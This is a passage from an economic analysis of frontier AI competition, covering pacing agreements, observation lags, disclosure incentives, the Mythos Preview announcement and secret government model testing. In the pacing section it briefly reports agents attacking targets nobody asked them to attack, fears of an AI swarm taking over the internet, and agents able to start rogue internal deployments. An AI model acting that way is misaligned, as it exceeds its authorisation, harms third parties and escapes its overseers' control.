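Rivals see an AI developer's internal progress only after a delay, called the **observation lag**, *L*. Fudenberg and Koh add this lag to the model by assuming that a new AI system stays inside the company for *L* units of time before release. The system can earn profits, cause a disaster or be seen by the rival only after it is released.

Suppose both firms are pacing and one secretly begins to race:

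1. After *L*, it releases its first model from the faster program. The rival sees this and begins to race too.
2. The rival's own faster models take another *L* to reach the market. Until then, the cheater competes against models that are still improving at the slow pace, and its lead grows to (1 − *g*)*L*.
3. From then on both firms improve at full speed, and the cheater keeps its lead until a disaster occurs.

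In the example, the value of the cheater's future profits shrinks by 0.15 per unit of time during the second step, after growth, discounting and the hazard. Profits from this period are therefore worth 6.67 × (1 − e^(−0.15*L*)). Everything afterwards is worth 4 × e^(−0.15*L*). The total value of racing in secret is

6.67 − 2.67e^(−0.15*L*)

This equals 4 if there is no lag, and it rises toward 6.67 as the lag grows. It passes 5, the value of pacing, when *L* is about 3.1, and pacing breaks down for any longer lag. A higher hazard lets firms tolerate a longer lag, as the same formulas show:

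| Hazard | Longest lag at which both firms will pace |
|---|---|
| 0.08 | They race at any lag |
| 0.12 | 1.1 |
| 0.15 | 3.1 |
| 0.18 | 7.1 |
| 0.25 | They can pace at any lag |

Transparency about internal progress therefore matters most at intermediate levels of danger, but even there it only makes pacing possible. Racing by both firms remains an equilibrium at every lag, so two firms that each expect the other to race will both race.

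In this model, the only punishment for cheating is a dangerous race. A government could impose a less harmful one. At a lag of 4, racing in secret is worth 5.20, or 0.20 more than pacing. A one-off penalty of slightly more than a fifth of a time unit's profit, imposed when the faster model appears, would therefore make pacing more profitable. The three American state laws don't limit the pace of development, but a state could fine a developer that promised in its published framework to pace and then broke that promise.

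### The gap between internal and released models

Developers commonly use their best models internally for weeks or months before a possible release, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues. Anthropic's Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking abilities, was available inside the company for at least six weeks before Anthropic announced it.

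If one unit of time in the example were a year, a six-week lag would be far below the limit of 3.1, but that comparison means little because the other numbers are invented. The advantage from secrecy also depends on how much a company can achieve during the lag, so six weeks of hidden work gives a larger lead when AI is improving quickly.

The American disclosure laws do little to shorten this lag for competitors, because public reports are due only at release and summaries of internal use go to state offices. Officials may learn about a developer's progress sooner, but in the model the competitors' reaction is what deters cheating.

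Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress, for instance through outside evaluators who work inside the company. The strategy that sustains pacing requires a firm to know only whether its rival is still keeping to the agreed pace, so an evaluator could publish a yes or no and keep the test results private. That would avoid much of the imitation that detailed capability reports might cause.

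The model also assumes that unreleased AI systems are harmless. When both firms pace, their released systems stay at the safety threshold, but their internal systems exceed it by *g* × *L*, which is 1.5 units of capability with a lag of 3. METR studied agents inside four AI companies and found that the agents could plausibly have started small rogue deployments, so assuming internal systems are harmless is probably too generous. Two firms that both kept to their agreement could therefore still face some risk of disaster.

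### The temptation to stop second

*Racing to Ruin* studies firms that develop at full speed until they stop. Stopping is permanent, perhaps because the firm has broken up the teams and infrastructure it would need to restart. The danger lasts until every firm has stopped. A firm that stops keeps earning money from its existing technology, but earns less if its rival keeps developing.

When each firm can see immediately when the other stops, competition pushes the technology no further than the point at which a firm would stop even if it believed its rival's technology would never improve again. Past that point, the extra profit from a better model no longer justifies the danger. A firm that stops there knows its rival will see it and stop too, so neither goes further. Fudenberg and Koh note that the argument also works with more than two firms.

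Stopping is less attractive to a firm when its rival takes time to notice. Until the rival notices, it keeps developing, so the firm that stopped loses ground and the danger continues. If the delay is long enough, each firm does better to race forever, even though both would prefer to stop together.

In the paper's main example, *r* is 0.1, the hazard is 1, α is 0.5 and β is 0.25. Stopping together is worth 10 times current profit, while racing forever is worth 1.18 times current profit. If a firm knows its rival will stop once it learns that the firm has stopped, the firm gains by stopping first as long as the rival takes less than 15 units of time, on average, to find out.

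Even then, each firm would rather stop second, because the firm that stops second has a slightly better model. Both may therefore continue for a while, each waiting for the other to stop, as in a war of attrition. But faster detection shrinks this advantage without reducing the danger of continuing, so neither firm is willing to wait long. Under some further assumptions, the firms' expected overshoot past the safe stopping point is at most roughly proportional to the average detection lag.

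### How faster detection can break an agreement

So far, each firm has been certain that its rival will stop once the rival learns that the firm has stopped. Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that the rival may be a type that never stops. **Trust** is a firm's belief that its rival is rational, meaning that the rival would stop in response.

Suppose each firm in the example thinks there is about an 8 percent chance that the other is rational. They could still stop early, either by both stopping at an agreed time or by one stopping first and hoping the other follows. Given the payoffs, faster detection has opposite effects on these two plans.

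| | Average lag of 3.3 | Average lag of 1 | Average lag of 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop at the agreed time | 1.51 | 1.51 | 1.51 |
| Break the agreement and race until the rival has visibly stopped | 1.45 | 1.65 | 1.77 |
| Stop first, with no agreement | 0.88 | 1.07 | 1.24 |
| Race forever | 1.18 | 1.18 | 1.18 |

When detection is slowest, a firm does best to keep the agreement. It could keep racing until it had confirmed that its rival had stopped, but confirmation takes a long time and the danger continues meanwhile. There is therefore an equilibrium in which both rational firms stop at once, and another in which they race forever.

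At an average lag of 1, a firm loses so little by waiting for confirmation that waiting is the better choice. Both firms reason this way, so the agreement collapses. Stopping first is still too risky, because it is worth 1.07 while racing forever is worth 1.18, so every equilibrium now ends in disaster.

At an average lag of 0.4, stopping first is worthwhile because a rational rival will soon find out and follow, which makes up for the chance that the rival never stops. Early stopping is possible again, but one firm now stops first and the other follows. The agreement breaks down when the average lag falls below about 2.3, and a firm becomes willing to stop first when it falls below about 0.56.

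The recovery is partial. At a detection lag of 0.4, the model's upper bound on the chance that two rational firms race forever is about 75 percent. Instant detection would lower this bound to about 30 percent.

However, the problem arises in a narrow range of cases. With the example's other numbers unchanged, faster detection first breaks the agreement and then makes early stopping possible again only if trust is between about 7 and 12 percent. If trust is higher, a firm becomes willing to be the first to stop before the agreement breaks down.

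This result is a reason to be careful about modest improvements in monitoring. If companies distrust each other and plan to pause on the same day, a system that confirms each pause fairly quickly may tempt them all to wait for another to pause first. Current disclosure laws don't even require developers to announce that they have slowed or stopped training, so competitors would have to infer it from a lack of new models.

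### Unknown dangers, extra rivals and unreliable reports

Both papers are theoretical, and the firms in their models know exactly how dangerous the technology is, whereas real developers disagree about the danger. In the pacing example, a company that believed the hazard was 0.08 would value joint racing at 5.56 and joint pacing at 5, so it would race even if it could see its rival perfectly, and a more worried rival could not deter it. Disclosing accidents might then matter more than disclosing progress, because evidence of danger could change the company's mind.

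The outcome also depends on whether the danger ends when development does. In an earlier draft of *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh considered a risk that persists after every firm has stopped. Firms then respond to how much the risk would grow with further development, so a severe but constant risk gives them no reason to stop. A uniformly higher risk even prolongs the race, because firms that may soon lose everything have less to protect. They also suggested in that draft that if both leading firms' models contribute to the danger, one firm's decision to stop may make continued development safer for the other and so encourage the other to continue.

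Two firms are too few to represent the AI industry. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* estimated that freely downloadable models were four to eight months behind the best private ones. That estimate is now dated, but it illustrates how soon others could take over if the leaders stopped. An agreement also becomes more fragile as more companies have to keep it. If a developer believes each of five rivals is 90 percent likely to cooperate, and their decisions are independent, the chance that all five will cooperate is only 59 percent.

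In the models, firms may observe each other with a delay, but what they observe is always accurate. A firm either learns its rival's exact past capability or receives definite proof that the rival has stopped. In practice, an AI developer could deliberately release a weaker model and keep its best one secret, so the release would reveal little. Under the strategy of racing forever after any breach, a company that wrongly concluded that its rival had broken an agreement would also start the race that the agreement was meant to prevent.

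The models probably understate how readily firms would slow down, because they assume that firms care only about profit. In the models, a disaster costs a firm only its own future income. Fudenberg and Koh point out that firms would slow down more readily if they also cared about harm to others. But the prospect of a permanent lead would give firms a stronger reason to race.

### The 2026 proposals to pace development

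In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement urging the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed for pacing. Anthropic's chief executive took up the phrase that September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, where he argued that companies must slow the improvement of their models so that safety work can keep up (Amodei, 2026).

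Amodei gave two reasons for this change of view. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the whole internet. He argued that an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce such risks.

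The essay set out three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, so they could check its safety practices and report incidents. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately and on its own.

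This order fits Fudenberg and Koh's results, because firms can't sustain a conditional agreement if they can't check each other. But the evaluators would have to tell competitors, or a government able to impose penalties, whether a company was keeping its promises. If they reported only to the company, the observation lag would stay the same.

Leaders of other large AI companies soon supported a slowdown, according to *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026). Fudenberg and Koh name Sam Altman of OpenAI, Hassabis and Elon Musk among them. In November, Amodei said in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. He also proposed legislation that would include risk assessments, audits, pacing and a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. In the same essay he disclosed a training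 delay at Anthropic, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). It is too early to tell whether rivals will slow down when they see Anthropic doing so.

The most common objection is that if careful companies slow down, others will press ahead. The models partly support this objection. In the pacing example, a firm that paces while its rival races gets 2.22, compared with 4 if it races too. The objection is weaker when a company promises to slow down only on condition that its rivals do, because it can withdraw the promise as soon as it sees a rival speeding up. The objection is strongest where developers can't observe each other well, as may be the case between the United States and China. In his essays, Amodei accepts that it would be difficult to check whether authoritarian governments were complying, and he rejects a complete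 pause partly because he fears such governments would build powerful AI first.

Slowing down would also delay the benefits of AI, even if everyone cooperated. Amodei, whose father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, acknowledged this but judged that progress would still seem fast. By contrast, Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objected that Amodei asserts, without really arguing, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

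Other critics, including the writer Cory Doctorow and the investor Ben Horowitz, have warned that government intervention could mainly protect established companies and their profits. This warning is worth taking seriously because the Danish concrete suppliers stopped undercutting each other once they could see each other's prices. Competition law exists partly to prevent rivals from jointly limiting their efforts, and Amodei concedes in his September essay that some useful coordination would need government support for legal reasons.

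In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms slow down only because of the danger, not to restrict competition. With no hazard, each firm in the example would earn 10 by racing and 5 by pacing. But development is free in the model, whereas real companies spend large sums on training. An agreement to train less would save them money even if the danger were small, so a government that approved one would need its own evidence of the risk.

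## What published evaluations signal to customers, investors and governments

A government or customer that wants evidence about an AI model usually has to start with what its developer has published. Developers issued system cards before any law required them. Economists have a theory of why companies volunteer such information, which also helps explain what a legal duty changes.

### Why silence looks like bad news

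Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed in 1981 that when a company can prove its product is good, people take its silence as a sign that the product is bad. The best companies publish first. Those that stay silent then look worse on average, so the best of them have a reason to publish too. Economists call this **unravelling**.

Suppose five developers have safety scores of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. Readers can check any published score, and they value each silent developer at the average score of all the silent ones.

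| Developers still silent | Value of silence | Who gains by publishing if it is free | Who gains if publishing costs 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five | 3 | 4 and 5 | 4 and 5 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 1 and 2 | 1.5 | 2 | Nobody |
| 1 | 1 | Nobody | – |

If publishing is free, every developer except the lowest publishes, and readers can work out who the lowest is. If publishing costs 0.8, the two lowest stay silent, because Developer 2 would be worth 2 − 0.8 = 1.2 after publishing, less than the 1.5 it is worth if it stays silent.

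In this example, a developer with score *k* publishes at cost *c* if *k* − *c* is greater than (*k* + 1)/2, the average of all scores up to its own. This simplifies to *k* > 1 + 2*c*. Each extra 0.5 of cost therefore stops about one more developer from publishing, and at a cost of 2 nobody publishes.

### Why some developers stay silent anyway

Writing a report is cheap for a large developer, but publishing it can hurt the developer in other ways. Robert Verrecchia showed in 1983 that if disclosure harms a company's competitive position, companies with mediocre news can stay silent without readers assuming the worst. An AI developer might lose more by showing rivals what its model can do, or by setting a precedent for later safeguards, than it would gain in reputation.

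Readers may also doubt that a silent company has anything to publish, as Ronald Dye pointed out in 1985. Suppose each of the five developers has a 50 percent chance of having run the safety test. The silent group then includes good developers with no results, so readers value silence at about 2.6. Developers that scored 1 or 2 can hide in this group even if publishing is free. If the chance were 90 percent, readers would value silence at only about 1.7, and a developer that scored 2 would publish.

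Unravelling also depends on readers being suspicious enough of silence. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested this in a laboratory game in which one player had private information and chose whether to show it to another. Players disclosed good news and withheld bad news. Many recipients were not skeptical enough about silence unless they got repeated feedback. The players who withheld information predicted recipients' reactions accurately on average, so they had good reason to think that hiding bad news would benefit them.

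Even slight credulity among readers can stop the unravelling. If readers move only halfway from the overall average of 3 toward the true average of the silent developers, they value developers 1 and 2 at 2.25 instead of 1.5. Developer 2 then prefers to stay silent even if publishing costs nothing. AI customers may be slow to correct this mistake because they rarely find out how a silent developer's model would have performed on a test for biological weapons.

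### What a mandate adds and removes

If publishing costs 0.8, a mandate changes the behavior of only developers 1 and 2, because the other three would publish anyway. Developer 2's value falls from 1.5 to 1.2 and developer 1's from 1.5 to 0.2. All the new information is therefore about the weakest developers. This is a good argument for a mandate, because customers and officials most need to identify those developers.

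A law can also make published results more believable by penalizing false statements. This matters because unravelling requires proof, and few outsiders can repeat a developer's test of whether its model helps with biological weapons.

A mandate removes what readers could infer from a developer's willingness to publish. Suppose half of all developers are careful throughout their work, and only the careful ones publish voluntarily. A customer who sees a report then knows that the developer is careful. Once the law makes every developer publish, a customer who sees a report knows only that there is a 50 percent chance the developer is careful, unless the report's contents provide further evidence.

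A careful developer can still stand out by doing more than the law requires. Anthropic's public risk reports on internal models and its decision to admit outside evaluators could do this. These measures cost more than a system card did, so a mandate may raise the cost of showing that a company is unusually careful. I know of no study that has measured this effect among AI developers.

### One result for two audiences

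Everybody prefers a high safety score to a low one, but people disagree about whether a high score for a dangerous capability is good news. People can use a model that finds security flaws well to protect software or to break into it. A government therefore treats a high score on that test as a warning, while a security company sees it as a reason to buy the model.

*Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (Farrell and Gibbons, 1989) studies a speaker whose claims cost nothing to make and can't be checked. In one example, a firm wants its lenders to think it is profitable and its union to think it is not. Neither should believe what the firm says in private, but a public claim reaches both, so the firm's two incentives to lie can cancel out and make the claim credible.

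The same thing could happen with an AI model. Suppose a developer claims that its model is good at hacking, and buyers will pay an extra $10 million if they believe the claim. If it is false, they soon find out, and the developer makes only $4 million from it. If the government believes the claim, it requires safeguards that cost $6 million.

In private, the developer would tell every buyer that its model was strong and tell the government that it was weak. In public it has to choose:

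- If the model is strong, telling the truth brings 10 − 6 = $4 million, while calling it weak brings nothing.
- If the model is weak, exaggerating brings 4 − 6 = −$2 million, so the developer again does better by telling the truth.

Both audiences can therefore believe a public statement that neither could have believed in private. Farrell and Gibbons call this **mutual discipline**.

Developers will report their models' capabilities honestly only if the government's response is neither too mild nor too severe. If the required safeguards cost less than $4 million, developers with weak models will exaggerate what their models can do. If the safeguards cost more than $10 million, developers with strong models will understate it. An expected fine of $1 million for lying would widen the range in which developers are honest to between $3 million and $11 million.

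The developer might also be vague. If uncertain buyers would still pay for a strong model and an uncertain government would not yet act, a developer with a strong model could collect the whole $10 million this way. Farrell and Gibbons found that a speaker may prefer to be vague even when both audiences would believe an honest public statement. This gives lawmakers a reason to require developers to report specific results.

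Gertner, Gibbons and Scharfstein (1988), in *Simultaneous Signalling to the Capital and Product Markets*, analyzed another pair of audiences, investors and a competitor, who both see a company's financing contract. They found that strong and weak companies often choose the same contract, which economists call **pooling**, so neither audience learns which is which.

Disclosure lowers the cost of raising money for strong companies and increases it for weak ones. These effects cancel out on average, so whether companies do better by disclosing depends on how their competitors react. Suppose strong and weak companies are equally common. A strong company earns 10 if its competitor stays out of the market and 6 if the competitor enters, while a weak one earns 4 and 2 in the same cases.

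A competitor enters if it knows the company is strong and stays out if it knows the company is weak. Companies that reveal their type therefore earn 5 on average. Companies that hide it earn 7 if a competitor that can't tell strong companies from weak ones stays out, and 4 if it enters.

The same reasoning suggests that AI developers will publish vague results when clear ones would provoke rivals who are not yet worried. If rivals already assume the worst, developers have less reason to be vague.

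### What Anthropic published about Mythos Preview

Anthropic's announcement of Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026 shows how one disclosure can address several audiences. California's law was already in force, so the system card may have been compulsory, but the rest of the announcement was voluntary.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) said that the model had found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It described three that developers had since fixed. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Another had been in the video software FFmpeg for 16 years, and automated tools had run the faulty line five million times without detecting it.

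For many unfixed flaws, Anthropic published only a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a document. Anyone who later sees the document can check it against the code, but the code alone doesn't reveal what the document says. This let Anthropic commit to its claims without helping attackers.

The announcement was a warning, but much of it would also interest buyers and officials. It reported the highest scores of any model on several software tests and gave the price participants would pay once their free credits ran out. It said the capabilities showed why the United States and its allies needed to keep a "decisive lead" in AI, and mentioned continuing talks with American officials.

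Anthropic did not plan to release the model generally. It gave access to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organizations, and committed up to $100 million in usage credits. Giving up ordinary sales made its claims more believable, because a developer with an unremarkable model would lose money by holding it back. But the restriction also kept most outsiders from checking the claims. For this reason, a skeptic quoted by the AI critic Marcus in *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?* thought the announcement "smells overhyped."

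### How customers, rivals and governments responded

The danger Mythos posed helped attract customers. Federal agencies and companies in many industries rushed to get access to it, according to *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS.

CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks* notes that other leading companies made similar announcements about their own models. OpenAI's Daybreak program also added to the money going into finding flaws. The companies were already developing these abilities, so it isn't clear how much of this was a reaction to Anthropic.

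Governments reacted in several ways. The British government's AI Security Institute published its own test results in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, which found a significant improvement in multi-step attacks. In May the US Commerce Department signed agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). In June President Trump signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity, which CSIS traces to Mythos.

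The most damaging response for Anthropic came on June 12, when the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, ordered it to suspend exports of two successors, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and to keep foreign nationals from using them. Global Government Forum's *US forces Anthropic to shut down latest AI models* (2026) reported that Anthropic disabled access to both. By October, Anthropic was offering a later version, Mythos 5.1, to approved security professionals.

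Officials issued the order in response to what the models could do, and might have done so without the April announcement. Still, the order gave other developers a reason to expect a damaging reaction if they described a model as dangerous. In the two-audience example, developers with strong models begin to understate what those models can do when they expect such a reaction.

### Checking the claims from outside

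Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence in June and reached different conclusions about Mythos’ ability to find flaws and its ability to exploit them.

The evidence on exploiting flaws was strong. Epoch AI, a research organization, combined about 15 cybersecurity benchmarks into one index and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 about three months ahead. Some skeptics had thought the two models were equally good, partly because they relied on scores from an early version of Mythos Preview that was much weaker than the one Anthropic gave its partners.

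The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. Serious flaws recorded at 21 organizations were 142 percent above their 2025 level in April and 262 percent above it in May. But Anthropic had also paid for extensive searching, so older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. In curl, a heavily checked code library that other AI tools had already scanned, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concluded that the model's advantage probably lay more in raising fewer false alarms and judging which flaws mattered most.

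Anthropic's two claims were therefore more than hype, though the public evidence supported one much better than the other. Epoch AI could show this partly because Anthropic's competitors had also published results. Epoch took many of its scores from other companies' system cards and safety reports, and others from British government testers and public leaderboards. If all these results had gone only to a government office, outsiders would have had little to compare with Anthropic's figures.

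### Reporting to the government in confidence

The federal arrangement that followed Mythos is much more secretive. The June executive order set up a voluntary framework that gives the government access to models up to 30 days before release, and it classified the process for testing their hacking abilities. The White House then decided not to publish the framework, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). If CSIS is right about the order's origins, a very public disclosure helped bring about this secrecy.

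Government officials also told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests models for the Commerce Department, to stop issuing public reports but continue its evaluations, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

Confidential reporting avoids alarming rivals, although it also prevents a result that shows a wide lead from reassuring them. Officials may also learn more from confidential reports than from public ones. *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* assumed that nobody could check the speaker's claims, but *Lobbying with two audiences* considers claims that the speaker can prove. When claims are provable, there is no mutual discipline, and the speaker sometimes reveals everything to each audience in private but not when both are listening.

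The speaker always prefers to communicate publicly in those cases. A developer that would rather publish than report privately is therefore not necessarily more open. Government testers who can use a model themselves don't have to rely on its developer's description, so their position is closer to this situation than to cheap talk.

Confidentiality weakens the signal to customers. If the five developers reported their scores only to an authority that published nothing, and none published separately, readers would value them all at 3. The best developers would still have a reason to publish on their own, but they may not be able to cite the federal hacking tests if those results are also secret.

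Customers might treat government approval as a signal, but they can learn little from it unless they know what the government tested. The framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks but doesn't clearly define either term, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). It excludes open models, which anyone can download.

*The White House’s Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* (Londoño, 2026), an article for the libertarian Cato Institute, argued that such secrecy defeats the purpose of testing. Outsiders can't tell whether the evaluators are competent, and they may suspect that companies are approved or rejected because of their political friends or enemies. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) added that the large companies that have seen the rules can prepare for them while others have to guess.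 Axios reported in September that even those large companies could not photograph the final document.

The criticism about trust seems to me the stronger of the two, because it applies even if the framework is well designed. Events since August have made it harder to dismiss. By November, staff at the testing center were reporting informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about their independence, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration also declined to hand over key documents after a freedom-of-information lawsuit.

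A government can have developers share different information with different recipients instead of choosing between full publication and secrecy. In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) proposed that developers disclose training methods and commercial plans only to governments, but share information about risks, incidents and safeguards with independent experts and with other developers that do the same. They acknowledge that the two categories overlap; a new way of controlling a model, for example, may also make it more useful. Their proposal would send evidence of dangerous capabilities to competitors, so such results could still cause alarm.

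The authority could also publish its conclusions and criteria while keeping the sensitive details of its tests secret. Britain's published evaluation of Mythos Preview shows that a government can report on a dangerous model without releasing it. Senator Budd's office (2026) released a letter urging the White House to let the American center publish its research where possible. Londoño accepts that details useful to attackers should stay secret, but sees no such reason to hide the definition of a covered model or the standards it must meet.

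## How a duty to publish results can discourage testing

The five developers in the unravelling example already knew their safety scores and only had to decide whether to publish them. A real developer also decides whether to run the test, and it may prefer not to if it must publish whatever it finds.

Steven Matthews and Andrew Postlewaite analyzed this problem in 1985. As *Covert Learning and Disclosure* (Escudé, 2023) describes their model, the seller chooses between a test that fully reveals a product's quality and no test. *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010), a review of the field, gives the hypothetical example of a drug company that limits its studies of side effects because it would have to disclose all the findings.

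### A worked example

Suppose a product is worth 100 to buyers if it is safe and nothing if it is unsafe, and each is equally likely. Neither the seller nor the buyers know which it is, so without a test it sells for 50. A test costs *c* and reveals whether the product is safe.

If the seller must publish every result, a tested product sells for 100 half the time and for nothing the other half. Testing therefore earns the seller 50 − *c* on average, which is less than the 50 an untested product sells for, so nobody tests.

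Now suppose the seller may withhold a bad result, and buyers still pay 50 for a product with no published test. The seller gets 100 after a good result and 50 after a bad one, which averages 75 − *c* after subtracting the cost of the test. Testing pays whenever *c* is below 25.

Buyers will eventually realize that some silent sellers are hiding failures, and they will pay less for products without a published result. This makes testing more attractive, because a seller that hasn't tested now gets less too. If every seller tests, buyers will infer that any product without a published result failed and pay nothing for it, so testing is profitable at any cost below 50.

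| Rule | Average earned by testing | Earned without testing | When sellers test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sellers must publish every result | 50 − *c* | 50 | Never |
| Sellers may withhold bad results, and buyers trust silence | 75 − *c* | 50 | If *c* is below 25 |
| Sellers may withhold bad results, and buyers read silence as failure | 50 − *c* | 0 | If *c* is below 50 |
| Sellers must test and publish | 50 − *c* | Not allowed | Always |

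All this testing leaves sellers worse off, because each earns 50 − *c* on average when they all test and would earn 50 if none did. In *Test Design and Minimum Standards*, DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz (2019) found the same problem in a more general model, where sellers pay for a test that they would skip if buyers could see that they had skipped it.

When sellers must publish their test results, buyers who see no result can believe that there was no test, so a seller can skip testing without being suspected of hiding a bad result. This works only if an authority can discover hidden results. *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) assumes that it can, since a state can demand documents and question witnesses under oath.

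### Why some testing survives

The example is extreme because the seller can do nothing useful with the result. In Polinsky and Shavell's model, a firm can at least change its price.

Suppose a firm sells 10 − *h* − *p* units at price *p*, where *h* is the harm buyers expect from each unit. If production is free, the firm's maximum profit is (10 − *h*)²/4. The true harm is equally likely to be 0 or 8, so without a test buyers expect 4 and the firm earns 9. If it tests and publishes, it earns either 25 or 1, an average of 13, so it would pay up to 4 for the test. If it could hide a bad result and still earn 9, its average would be 17 and it would pay up to 8.

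In this example, the published information is worth 6 in buyers' gains and profits combined. A test that costs 5 is therefore worth running, but a firm with a duty to publish would not run it.

Polinsky and Shavell conclude that either a duty to publish or the freedom to stay silent can be better for society. A duty brings out bad news that firms would otherwise hide, while the freedom to stay silent leads more firms to test, so buyers hear more good news. Shavell (1994) was more favorable to a duty for sellers in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, concluding that voluntary disclosure gives people too much incentive to acquire information. Some information has no social value because it only tells people sooner what a thing is worth. In the first example, a test that only changed the price would cost society *c* and have no social benefit.

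A developer whose tests reveal dangerous AI capabilities can also respond with safeguards. Suppose the seller in the first example can make an unsafe product safe for 20. Even if it must publish the results, it now earns 90 − *c* on average by testing, so testing pays whenever *c* is below 40. Being allowed to hide a bad result wouldn't help the seller, because it would rather fix the product and advertise the fix. If the repair costs 60, testing under a duty to publish pays only when *c* is below 20, compared with 25 if the seller could stay silent. The duty discourages testing most when the developer expects problems that it can't fix cheaply.

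### Hunches and free tests

Developers often have a good idea of what a test will show. *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law* found that a duty to disclose no longer produces the best outcome when owners know more than buyers before investigating.

Suppose a safe product is worth 100 to buyers, an unsafe one is worth nothing, and a test costs 10. Half the sellers privately think their product has an 80 percent chance of being safe, and the other half think the chance is 20 percent. If sellers must publish their results, only the confident ones test. Buyers infer that untested products come from doubtful sellers and pay 20 for them, which is more than the 10 a doubtful seller would make on average by testing. If sellers could withhold bad results, the doubtful ones would test too, because buyers would assume that any product without a published result had failed. The duty to publish therefore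 means that the products that most need a test don't get one, although buyers at least know to be wary of them.

A developer may also avoid a test that costs nothing. Suppose officials think a model has a 30 percent chance of being dangerous, and they restrict models only when that chance is above 50 percent. The developer can release the model untested, but if it runs a perfectly accurate test and must publish the result, it faces a 30 percent chance of being restricted. The Commerce Department's order against Anthropic's models in June 2026 shows how much an official reaction can hurt a developer.

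Escudé studied senders who can gather information for free and without being observed. In equilibrium, these senders influence readers by choosing what not to learn rather than by deceiving them about their findings. However, this result depends on how readers respond when the sender has learned nothing. If the officials initially thought there was a 60 percent chance of danger, they would restrict an untested model, so the developer would run the test because it would have a 40 percent chance of clearing the model.

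### Requiring the test as well as the report

A duty to test removes the option of staying ignorant. In the first example, every seller would then test and publish, and buyers would know exactly what they were getting. Sellers would pay for the testing and publishing, and the money would be wasted if nobody could use the information to prevent harm.

Polinsky and Shavell point out that a duty to disclose would not discourage testing if the government could perfectly control what firms investigate. Regulators know too little to do that, so they specify a few tests. American bicycle makers, for example, must test their brakes with a 150-pound rider but not a heavier one, and need not test how long the brake cables last. Mattress makers must expose a mattress to a flame for 30 minutes but need not test for longer or check whether the smoke is toxic. A firm that must publish everything it learns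 still has a reason not to go beyond the required tests.

DeMarzo and colleagues found that sellers who choose their own pass-or-fail tests choose ones that are too easy. If a regulator set a higher minimum standard, the results would be more informative and fewer sellers would spend money on certification.

### Evidence from drug trials

The drug industry provides a partial test of the theory. Cunningham and colleagues found that drug development slowed after reporting rules for clinical trials became stricter in 2017. Companies that feared having to publish bad results might well have started fewer trials.

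But that fear doesn't explain why companies were less likely to start a trial when many related trials had results still to come. Cunningham and colleagues' own explanation, that companies were waiting to learn from their rivals, fits better.

Drug companies also can't avoid the reporting rules by skipping tests, because they can't sell a new drug without testing it. A company that dislikes the rules can still delay or abandon a drug. The drug evidence is therefore of little use for predicting what happens when a law requires companies to disclose results but leaves most testing optional.

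### Which AI laws require tests

The American laws come close to that arrangement. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an entry in an online collection of AI laws, summarizes the act as requiring large developers to "assess catastrophic risks". But the statute does so only indirectly, by requiring them to follow their own published frameworks and summarize the assessments they carry out under those frameworks.

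A developer that promises to test whether every new model can help with biological weapons breaks the law if it skips the test, so it has much more freedom if it promises to test only when it sees fit. Similarly, a developer must send the state a quarterly summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from using its models internally, but it largely decides how often and how thoroughly to assess that risk, even though its framework must describe how it does so.

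New York's amended act has the same structure. Because it requires developers to describe their methods in detail, a vague promise to test may not be enough. An earlier version of the bill, published by the New York State Senate, required a detailed testing procedure and records that would let outsiders repeat the tests. It also prohibited the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, so a developer that hadn't tested its model would have struggled to defend releasing it. The amended act contains neither the record-keeping rule nor the prohibition.

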